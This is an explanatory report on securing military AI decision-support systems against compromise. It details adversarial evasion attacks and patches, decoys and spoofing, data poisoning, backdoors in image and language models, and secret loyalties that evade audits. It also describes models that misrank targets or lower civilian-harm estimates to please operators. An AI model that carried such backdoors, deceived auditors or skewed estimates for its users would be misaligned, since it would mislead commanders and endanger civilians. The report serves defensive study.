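# Securing military AI decision-support systems against compromise and misleading recommendations

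## What are military AI decision-support systems, and what would it mean to compromise one?

A military AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to process military data and give a human decision-maker assessments, rankings or options. Armed forces use these systems to search satellite images, rank possible targets, match weapons to them and plan supply. An officer formally makes the decision but increasingly works from information assembled by software, so an adversary who can alter that information gains some influence over what the officer orders.

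### Definition and limits

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support software to the 1970s, when it relied on intricate decision trees to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Machine learning has since shifted the work from writing rules to training on data.

The literature offers no single definition of a modern AI decision-support system (AI-DSS). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes it by six functions. An AI-DSS takes in many kinds of data and keeps them in one knowledge base. It generates information suited to a particular user's job, and it lets users build their own displays and reports. It automates steps that follow a decision, such as drafting and sending an order. It shares the knowledge base with other authorised users,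 and it connects directly to existing systems, including the one that controls US Army artillery. The direct connection removes slow and error-prone retyping, but also a step at which someone used to look at the numbers.

Unlike an AI-DSS, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without a person's input at the time. With an AI-DSS, a person decides whether to act on the software's output before force is used, which is why Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover these systems. Some decision-support systems nevertheless come close to being autonomous weapons. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a system from the Chinese arms maker Norinco that dispatches drones, tracks targets, devises strike plans and distributes firing information. According to the company's own video, nearly everything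 except the command to fire happens autonomously. This is still decision support by the definition above, although the person does little more than approve or reject a strike.

### Systems in use

The best-documented example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to US forces, at a time when drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analytics company Palantir took over as the main industry partner. The project's flagship product is the Maven Smart System (MSS), a map-based platform that combines intelligence feeds, marks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them. The Middle East command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has drawn on more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic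 and International Studies (CSIS).

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried MSS in August 2020, without much success, and by 2022 had made it central to its targeting. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) first reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Most accounts of the system now repeat this comparison. The result comes from exercises that progressed from simulations to live fire against practice targets. It is good evidence about efficiency but no evidence about how the system performs when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

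The number of MSS users has since grown quickly, from about 20,000 in 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026. By September it was over 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says MSS has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office took over responsibility for MSS in March 2026. That office has since become the Super Intelligence Office (SIO), according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

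Maven's largest test was the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Officials credit Maven with helping to strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The Washington Post, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, running Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Claude is one part of a larger system, so Defense One (2026) cautions against concluding that it picks the targets. Computer-vision models label objects in images, a separate algorithm ranks aircraft or artillery for a strike, and Claude answers questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

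Sources disagree on whether these systems have made targeting better or only faster. CSIS says that MSS speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm.

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, in the Gaza war. Most of what the public knows about them comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. Lavender is essentially a database of people. According to Wood and colleagues, it combines phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, then ranks people by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Gospel does comparable work for buildings, tunnels and other structures. Israel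 maintains that a human operator approves every lethal action, and has played down the technology as a glorified Excel sheet.

Ukraine has the Delta system. China's armed forces have shown an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets and allocate resources, according to Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) reports that Chinese aerospace researchers have also presented a set of cooperating language-model agents for satellite surveillance. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia as another adopter and links to a January 2026 press report on a Russian system for front-line decisions.

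### How a model learns from data

Most attacks on these systems exploit the way a model acquires its behaviour. A model is a mathematical function, f(x; θ). The input x might be a satellite image, and θ stands for the parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The output might be a score for each of the labels "tank", "truck" and "bus". Training starts from examples that people have already labelled. An algorithm runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct label (the "loss"), works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the loss, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times, until the average loss over the training examples is low. Developers then test the model on examples they held back from training. A language model learns the same way from text, where the "label" is the next word. The rule an image model uses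 to recognise a tank is spread across its parameters in a form that nobody can simply read, and no person ever wrote it down. A model's behaviour therefore depends on the input, the training examples and the parameters, and an adversary who can change any of these can change the output.

### One recommendation, from sensor to commander

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sketches how a target might come to a commander's attention. In its example, analysts ask an AI-DSS to find and prioritise targets in their area. Following that request through the system shows where an adversary could interfere.

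A decision-support system starts with data from sensors and reports. In the memo's example, the data are intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of concealed vehicles at a candidate site, and social media posts in which nearby civilians mention unusual military movement. The enemy can influence all three without access to any military computer, by staging radio traffic, parking decoys or writing the posts.

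Data fusion software then converts the reports to a common format and matches them by place and time, so that three fragments become one site supported by three kinds of evidence. An intruder with access to a feed or database could shift a timestamp, change coordinates or delete a report that does not fit. Fusion can also make a deception that began outside the network more convincing, because three planted clues look like three independent pieces of evidence. Blake argues in the opinion piece *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that having many entry points and several models interacting in real time makes it harder to verify that data are accurate and untampered.

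The fused data then go to the models, which label the vehicles and summarise the intercepts. An adversary may have tampered with these models months earlier. In data poisoning, the adversary plants corrupted material among the training examples. A backdoor makes a model behave normally in tests and misbehave only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a model that directs fire at allied forces when the trigger appears.

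The system then produces a ranked list of targets. Each entry carries a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. Instead of adding a false target, an attacker could push a real one so far down the list that busy staff never reach it. Someone who can edit the stored priorities, or the data on nearby civilian buildings, could do this without touching the model. The confidence level offers limited protection because the model also produces it, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that classifiers can assign high confidence to wrong answers and that tools to detect such failures automatically are generally lacking.

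MSS marks possible targets in live video with yellow boxes on the analyst's screen. The user can select a target and compare the available aircraft or artillery by time to strike, distance and fuel. Tampering with the display software could hide a source or a warning without changing the underlying records.

In the memo's example, the analyst picks a priority target and asks for strike options. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in place. The revised plan uses a munition with a larger blast radius and includes a new collateral damage estimate. An adversary can also influence this step from a distance by making vehicles appear ready to leave, which puts the staff under time pressure and leads them to check less.

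Finally, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians. They exercise real judgement, but the quantities they weigh come from the same chain, so if it is corrupt, even a careful decision rests on wrong numbers. MSS also stores assessments of the damage after a strike, so a faked wreck or a staged repair could mislead the next round of planning.

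An attacker needs much more access at some of these points than at others. Anyone the sensors watch can use decoys or false posts, but altering a database, a model or a display requires access to a military network or to one of its suppliers.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers want an information system to have three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read what the system holds. Integrity means that its data and software are authentic and unaltered. Availability means that it works when its users need it. For the ranked target list, a breach of confidentiality lets the enemy learn which site is next and empty it. A loss of availability leaves the analysts without the list. A loss of integrity gives them a wrong list that still arrives on time and in the usual format.

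An outage is harmful, and more so as staffs shrink, because 20 people cannot do by hand what once took 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that cutting people and time from decisions leaves forces less resilient when an AI-DSS fails. But everyone notices an outage, so staff fall back on slower methods and technicians start looking for the fault. A misleading recommendation (an output that an adversary has arranged to steer the user towards a worse decision) triggers no such response. Staff keep working, fire munitions at empty ground or civilians, and pass the error to everyone who shares the knowledge base. At the pace of the Iran campaign, an attack that corrupted one recommendation in a hundred would affect three or four targets a day.

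Discovering the compromise does a second kind of harm, because officers who know that some recommendations were false have reason to doubt the sound ones. Blake expects that without certainty about the data, decisions will slow to the pace of the traditional methods that AI was supposed to replace. An attack on the system's integrity can therefore also reduce its availability.

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post from West Point's Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war, urges the United States to poison adversaries' training data covertly and predicts a decisive asymmetric advantage. The post is advocacy and should not count as evidence that such operations work. Manipulating a system's output is also harder than causing an outage, because the attacker must know the system well enough to push its output in a useful direction and may never learn whether the push succeeded.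 An outage in the first hour of an assault could easily do more damage than a month of slightly wrong rankings. The case for worrying most about integrity depends on how long a deception can last, and therefore on how likely users are to notice it.

### Compromise and ordinary failure

Compromise here means any deliberate interference with a system's data, model, software or inputs that makes its outputs serve the attacker. This is broader than the usual sense in computer security, which suggests a break-in. For example, a camera that accurately records a wooden decoy tank has lost no integrity in the technical sense, and a check for altered files would find nothing. If the model labels the decoy a tank and the staff strike it, the enemy still gets what it wanted. *Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) makes the underlying point that Maven and similar platforms are only as good as their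 inputs.

Many bad recommendations involve no enemy action. During the XVIII Airborne Corps exercises, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and developers improved the algorithm. A classifier trained on images taken in Europe or in winter may fail to find tanks in a desert. Outdated data can make a recommendation wrong even when the model works perfectly. US officials have told reporters that outdated intelligence was one cause of the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran.

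A model may also pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as misalignment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system whose training accidentally rewards easy confirmations, so it ranks low-value targets that are easy to verify above important ones that are hard to verify. They also describe one that lowers its estimates of civilian harm because operators prefer lower estimates.

Accidental errors and deliberate attacks can look identical on the analyst's screen, where either may appear as a mislabelled vehicle or a site ranked too high on the list. But an attacker can choose when the error occurs and which targets to affect, picking those where a mistake would most help the enemy. Attackers can also exploit ordinary weaknesses. If a model sometimes confuses buses with launchers, someone can cause that confusion deliberately. Test results for one kind of failure are therefore a poor guide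 to the other. A model that mislabels 2 per cent of a representative set of images may mislabel far more when the enemy decides what the camera sees.

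## How can false sensor data mislead a system that works as designed?

Anyone an AI-DSS's sensors observe can try to mislead it without tampering with its model, software or stored data. Some methods exploit the mathematics of machine learning, while others, such as decoys and staged radio calls, work on people as well as models.

### The mathematics of an evasion attack

An evasion attack is an input that someone has crafted or altered so that a sound, untampered model misreads it. The attacker essentially turns the training procedure around. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas the attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

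x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel brightnesses, and x' is the altered image. L is the loss for the correct label. Its gradient ∇L contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function replaces each number with +1 if brightening the pixel raises the loss, or −1 if darkening it does. The size of the change to each pixel is ε (epsilon), which the attacker keeps small so that people will not notice the change. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy with one of the founding formulations of such attacks.

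Suppose a toy model receives an image of four pixels with brightnesses of 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model computes a score z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄ − 1.5 and turns it into a probability of "tank" with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here z is 0.4, so the model gives "tank" a probability of 60 per cent. The loss rises when z falls, so the attacker darkens the first, third and fourth pixels and brightens the second, each by ε = 0.1. The pixels become 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, which lowers the score to −0.4 and the probability of "tank" to 40 per cent.

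Real images have far more pixels, which helps the attacker. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 0.01. Each pixel then moves the score by 0.0001, and because all of them move it in the same direction, the total shift is 1.0, more than in the toy example. Random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.01. A model can therefore cope well with a grainy picture and still fail on a clean-looking one that an attacker has prepared. Actual networks are not simple sums, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

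An attacker needs the model's parameters (white-box access) to compute the gradient. An attacker without them (black-box access) can submit many images and watch how the output changes, or can build a substitute model and hope that images that fool it also fool the real one. According to AFCEA's *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute have demonstrated this "transferability" many times.

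Changing pixels requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, point out that someone who has broken into the network could probably do more damage in other ways. They make an exception for images sent from one service to another for processing, which an eavesdropper could alter on the way. For most military purposes, though, the attacker has to change the physical scene being photographed.

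### From pixels to printed patches

A faint change to every pixel does not survive printing, distance and daylight. Attackers therefore use a patch, a small area in which they can choose any colours. Before printing the patch, they paste it digitally into many training images at random rotations, sizes and brightness levels, and adjust its design until it lowers the model's detection score on average.

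Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured what an adversarial decal loses when it is printed, placed on a vehicle and photographed from above. A printer reproduces only some colours, the decal must fit on a flat part of the vehicle, and a camera high above cannot record fine detail. Their decal was 2 metres wide, with 256 dots across. At 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, each pixel is about seven dots wide, and the camera averages the dots within it into one colour. In satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, the whole decal would be less than seven pixels wide.

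The attack loses even more of its effectiveness when one decal has to work on many images. On 24 simulated images, a printable decal designed separately for each image defeated the model every time, while a single decal designed for all vehicles, heights and positions defeated it in 42 per cent of them. An attacker who can digitally edit a known image has the easier task of designing for that image alone, but someone who paints a truck and waits for a drone needs a design that works across all these conditions.

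### What the experiments found

The best evidence that patches can work outdoors is five years old. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du and colleagues (2021) printed patches for a car detector whose parameters they knew, put them on or around three real cars, and filmed from above. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. The result depended heavily on the setting. A roof patch on a white car in sunlight cut confidence to 29 per cent of normal in a side street but only to 75 per cent in a car park. Patches laid around the car worked better than roof patches in computer tests but worse outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026) give the camera heights as about 40 and 60 metres, but they reprint the same field results and do not add a second outdoor test.

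Hartnett and colleagues, a team mostly from the RAND Corporation, found no frame in 22 video sequences in which a printed patch worked as intended. They had fixed patches about 1.2 metres square to a Jeep in the Californian desert, placed others along its route, and filmed it with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). When applied digitally, their larger patch had cut one detector's accuracy score from 0.71 to 0.02. The printed patches probably failed because of scale, since shrinking a digital patch to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to remove its effect. Only one patch had been designed with the random resizing that makes an attack robust, and it failed too. With only one such patch tested, the results are strong evidence that carelessly made patches fail but weaker evidence that well-made ones do.

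Shrestha and colleagues tested their decal in randomly varied simulations and broke down the results by camera height, angle and light. The decal stopped a model whose parameters they knew from detecting 69 per cent of vehicles when the camera looked down from a height of 19 to 30 metres. The rate fell to 18 per cent between 30 and 40 metres, and to 4 per cent above 50. It also fell as the camera tilted, from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Light made less difference, with rates of 17 per cent in the morning and 11 per cent in the evening.

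The choice of model mattered too. Four of the models were object detectors, which draw a box around each vehicle, and against these the decal never did more than 2.6 percentage points better than a control decal of the same size. Much of the apparent success of such attacks therefore comes from covering part of the vehicle, which a tarpaulin would also do. When the team printed the decal and photographed it on toy-sized vehicles at equivalent distances, it failed in all 21 usable pairs of images. That sample is too small to rule out the 12 per cent success rate found in simulation, because even a decal that worked 13 per cent of the time would fail 21 times in a row in one series out of 20.

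Aircraft on the ground look like easier targets because they are large and stationary. *ColorFD* (Guo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the detector's parameters. A program placed four plain coloured squares on each aircraft in an overhead image, ran the detector on the image, and read the confidence scores. It then combined the more successful arrangements and repeated the process for up to 100 rounds. Across three detectors and 407 aircraft, the main versions of the method hid between 71 and 95 per cent of the aircraft, while the detectors missed fewer than 5 per cent of unaltered ones. In a physical test, the team stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft, and the one detector they tried missed all four. However, the camera was stationary, and the method requires querying the detector many times. An enemy can rarely do that with a classified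 system, but may be able to do it with a commercial model on which the system is based.

A moving camera weakens attacks of this sort. *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) used a realistic video-game engine to test attack patterns on ten kinds of object, from cars to fire hydrants. The patterns succeeded in 78 per cent of trials with a fixed, raised camera and in 20 per cent when the camera flew over the object. The study also tested three published vehicle camouflages. From a fixed raised view, the best of them reduced a car's detection score to zero in all nine kinds of weather, but from the other four camera positions and paths the score averaged 0.46. Surveillance video also gives the defender many chances to detect a vehicle. If a decal hid a vehicle in 69 per cent of frames and each frame were independent, the vehicle would escape detection in ten frames in a row only about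 2 per cent of the time. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the true figure would be higher.

Other recent work leaves the same gap between simulation and the field. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its camouflage lowered the accuracy of unfamiliar detection models by at least 47 per cent. It transferred far better than the roof decal, perhaps because camouflage can cover more of the vehicle, but its physical evidence comes from a projector. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) relies on model cars at 1:24 scale. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) restricts its patterns to a fixed set of colours, much as real military camouflage does, but does not claim that they would hide anyone physically. Many forces use radar images because radar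 works at night and through cloud, but *SAIPAS* (2025) notes that nobody has physically demonstrated this kind of attack on such images.

### Decoys, false signals and staged calls

Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed decoys along with its attack drones. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes two types, one made of foam and one of wood. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small, cheap drone resembles an armed one. According to media reports, about half of the drones in these attacks are decoys. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Software that ranks air threats by their radar returns would receive an accurate return from each decoy but could still rank it as a weapon.

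Miller (2026) reports in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* that Russian troops have placed dummy soldiers in trenches to deceive Ukrainian drones. Deception is also becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the US Army's new concept of operations, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*.

False radio traffic can be even cheaper. Maurin, who served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, recounts pretending over the radio in January 2025 to be in a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone filmed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. The call had led the enemy to reveal who held it. An AI-DSS that transcribes and summarises intercepted calls would have processed this one correctly and still passed on false information. However,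 Maurin fooled human listeners, and describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin has since founded a company that makes decoys.

Attackers can also interfere with satellite navigation. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals, so a receiver loses its position and the crew usually notices. Spoofing replaces the signals with false ones, so the receiver reports a wrong position while appearing to work normally. In *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026), Lithuania describes Moscow steering Ukrainian drones onto NATO territory. Near the Strait of Hormuz, jamming targets the navigation systems of up to 1,000 ships a day, according to *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (Harding, 2026). The worry for decision support is that a drone could photograph a real launcher while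 its own position is wrong. The model would label the launcher correctly, but the system would attach coordinates that may belong to a village several kilometres away.

Ships also broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and anyone with a suitable transmitter can broadcast a false report. In November 2026, public tracking sites showed a nonexistent Iranian supertanker called Khat Shekan sailing past the US naval blockade. gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) noted that the ship had no track record. FleetLeaks' *Spoofed AIS Tanker Signal Poses as Iranian Ship at Hormuz* (2026) reports that the tracking firm TankerTrackers declared the signal false within hours, and that satellite images showed no vessel making the reported movements.

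### How data fusion spreads or exposes a false input

Whether data fusion spreads a false input or exposes it depends on how independent the combined reports are. Suppose about one site in a hundred contains a missile launcher, so the odds for any one site are roughly 1 to 100. A radio intercept, a thermal image and a social media post all point to a launcher at one site, and each is ten times as likely to appear if a launcher is there as if it is not. Software that treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds by 10 three times and arrives at 10 to 1, or 91 per cent. If one enemy unit staged all three, the second and third reports add nothing to the first, and the odds should be at most 1 to 10, or 9 per cent. The sensors worked and the arithmetic is correct, but the software has made an unlikely site a priority target because it wrongly assumed the reports were independent.

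The phantom tanker shows the opposite outcome, because whoever sent the signal controlled one channel and could not put a 300-metre ship into a satellite image. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025), published in the Australian Department of Defence's The Forge, recommends relying on different and independent kinds of sensor so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. Independent sensors also help detect ships that hide. *Dark Transits in Hormuz* (Sharma, 2026) explains that a tanker that switches off AIS is still visible to radar and satellites.

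A second sensor helps only if it covered the right place at the right time and the software treats an empty image as evidence against the report. A system that waits for confirmation and counts an empty image as "no information" would have kept the tanker on the map. Errors of omission are also easy to miss. In September 2026 the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises merchant shipping, reported that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of ships passing through Hormuz, while US naval data showed about 30 transits a day (JMIC, 2026). A planning tool that used only the tracking data would have missed much of the traffic, even with no false signals in its inputs.

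Cross-checking also takes time. Analysts needed hours to dismiss the tanker, but the delay did no harm because nobody had to act on it immediately. A commander who believes a launcher is about to move may have only minutes to act.

### Fragile attacks and cheap decoys

Hartnett and colleagues concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated. They add that an attack deserves concern only if nothing easier would do the job. Decoys and camouflage already create false targets and hide real ones at low cost, and on the published evidence, printed patches do not outperform them. The only outdoor success with real vehicles came from a team that knew the detector's parameters and filmed from 60 metres or lower, and the newest tests used miniatures.

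AFCEA's article gives the best reason to keep guarding against patches. Forces send cameras into areas the enemy controls, where the enemy has the time and motive to prepare the scene. Several conditions would also make patches more practical than the failed tests suggest. Small drones fly low enough for a decal to fill many pixels, parked aircraft may appear from nearly the same angle on every satellite pass, and a stolen or openly available model removes the need to guess how the system works. Developers can train models on attacked images, but only for attacks they have thought of. A patch also has an advantage over a dummy tank because it removes a real vehicle from the system's list of detections. An analyst who checks only the boxes on the screen will miss that vehicle, even though the patch would be obvious to anyone who looked at the picture.

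For now, decoys and false signals are the more likely way to mislead an AI-DSS from outside. Armies use them on a large scale, they require no knowledge of the model, and they can fool the human reviewer too. There is no public evidence of how often they fool AI in particular. Maurin expects that a system trained on confirmed decoys will learn to recognise them, at least until the decoys' makers change the design.

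Even with a good classifier, a defender has to choose between ignoring some armed drones and firing at decoys. If 100 drones were incoming, half of them decoys, and the software identified each kind correctly 90 per cent of the time, it would recommend ignoring five armed drones. A commander who cannot accept that has to fire at all 100, so the decoys draw fire even when the software identifies them correctly.

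## How can a model be corrupted before it is fielded?

An attacker can corrupt a model during development, usually through its training data. The attacker needs to succeed only once for the fault to spread to every unit that uses the model, whereas a decoy has to fool the model each time a sensor sees it.

### Poisoning an image model

Attackers can use data poisoning to give a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaves only when their trigger is present. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. In the best-known demonstration from *BadNets*, a classifier recognised ordinary stop signs but misidentified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

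Suppose a toy model separates tanks from trucks with the score z = 4s + bm − 2. Here s is 1 for a vehicle shaped like a tank and 0 for one shaped like a truck, and m is 1 if the vehicle has a white square on its roof and 0 otherwise. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) again turns the score into a probability of "tank". The untampered training images contain no white squares, so training on them does not move the parameter b away from zero. A tank scores 2, which gives a probability of 88 per cent, and a truck scores −2, which gives 12 per cent.

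The attacker adds pictures of tanks with white squares, each labelled "truck". For each one, the model's answer differs from the label, so the training algorithm lowers b. Suppose it lowers b by a tenth of the probability that the model gave to "tank", and leaves the other parameters unchanged. The first picture then lowers b by 0.088. After about 30 pictures, the model rates a marked tank as equally likely to be a tank or a truck. After about 110, it gives a marked tank a 12 per cent probability of being a tank, the same as it gives a real truck.

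Unmarked vehicles have m = 0, so their scores stay the same and a test on ordinary images does not reveal the backdoor. Ordinary images also cannot raise b back up, so the attacker needs the same 110 pictures whether the clean data contain a thousand images or a million. A real network, however, has no separate parameter for white squares. It must detect them using parameters that also serve other purposes, so training on clean data can weaken the backdoor.

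Bowen and colleagues also describe clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker adds correctly labelled but unrepresentative examples. For example, if a certain type of shed hides a launcher half the time, but the training images show it only with tractors inside, the model learns to dismiss such sheds. In principle, an enemy could supply these examples just by arranging what satellites photograph in peacetime.

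### Poisoning a language model

A language model learns to predict the next word, so a poisoned training document has to make the attacker's chosen text a likely continuation. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger phrase, and several hundred randomly chosen words and word fragments. A model trained on enough of these documents learns that nonsense follows the trigger, so it answers in gibberish when a user's text contains the phrase and writes normally otherwise.

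Poisoned training documents can also look like ordinary prose. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote documents in the style of forum answers, manual pages and software change notes that mentioned in passing that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command. Documents that stated this rule worked far better than sample conversations that demonstrated it, and they are harder to filter because they have no distinctive format. One trigger was any file path that included a particular company's name, which the victim's own request might contain. For a military model, the trigger might be the name of a unit or a town, in which case the attacker would not need to insert it once the model was in service.

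### Sabotage, subversion and secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides attacks on models into sabotage, which makes a model worse (for example, less accurate or more expensive to run), and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect because routine performance measurements reveal it. A target-recognition model that missed most launchers would fail its acceptance test, but one subverted to miss only launchers marked with a white square would pass.

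Subversion ranges from general bias to triggered backdoors to what Banerjee and Aarne call sophisticated secret loyalties. Researchers have demonstrated bias many times. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small, specialised data set) on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 were hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o then scored close to the maximum for bias. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an earlier attack that raised the share of negative responses from 0 to 40 per cent by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data.

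Banerjee and Aarne regard bias as the least worrying form, since testers can expose it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. That is a fair point about a general political slant, but a model that slightly underrated the readiness of one enemy brigade would be harder to catch, because testers would have to think of asking about that brigade and know the right answer.

Triggered backdoors are just as well established, at least for simple behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of an autonomous drone that works normally until it sees a certain visual marker, then fails to engage. They say such backdoors are already technically feasible, but report no case in a fielded weapon.

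A model has a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts such models by how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty and how much discretion the model has in acting on it. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is at the narrow end of both. At the broad end, the model would decide when and how to help the actor.

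In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first experimental examples that go beyond a fixed trigger. They fine-tuned three versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of a suitable kind. The models did this in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not. Auditors who could only converse with the models found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. When they did know, their best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts.

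These models still respond to only one kind of situation, and in one crude way. A model that schemes for its patron across many situations remains conjecture. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 lacked the agency and situational awareness this would require, but might soon acquire them. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, add that a deployed frontier model consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. That behaviour resembles a loyalty, but does not by itself show that anyone planted it.

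### How much poison an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Large models learn from so much text that planting even 0.1 per cent of it would be impractical, which suggested that they were fairly safe from outsiders. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute among others, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in their training data.

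The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion parameters, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The pattern also held in fine-tuning. When the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

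The figure of 250 documents may not apply to a backdoor that subtly alters military advice. Gibberish is about the easiest response for a model to learn, because the model only has to link the trigger to noise, whatever the situation. A backdoor that moves the wrong site to the top of a target list has to work in situations the attacker has never seen and produce a plausible list with plausible reasons each time. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour requires more documents. They also measured the backdoor straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, and did not test whether it survives the later stages that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. An analyst in a command post would notice gibberish and report it at once, so its effect would be closer to an outage than to a misleading recommendation.

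Lamerton and Roger provide some evidence that more complex behaviours take more poisoned examples to instil. In their setup, the model learned a backdoor with a fixed trigger after fewer than 1,000 examples. In the runs where they mixed a small proportion of poisoned examples into harmless conversations, they showed the model poisoned examples about 48,000 times, and the loyalty then appeared in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations.

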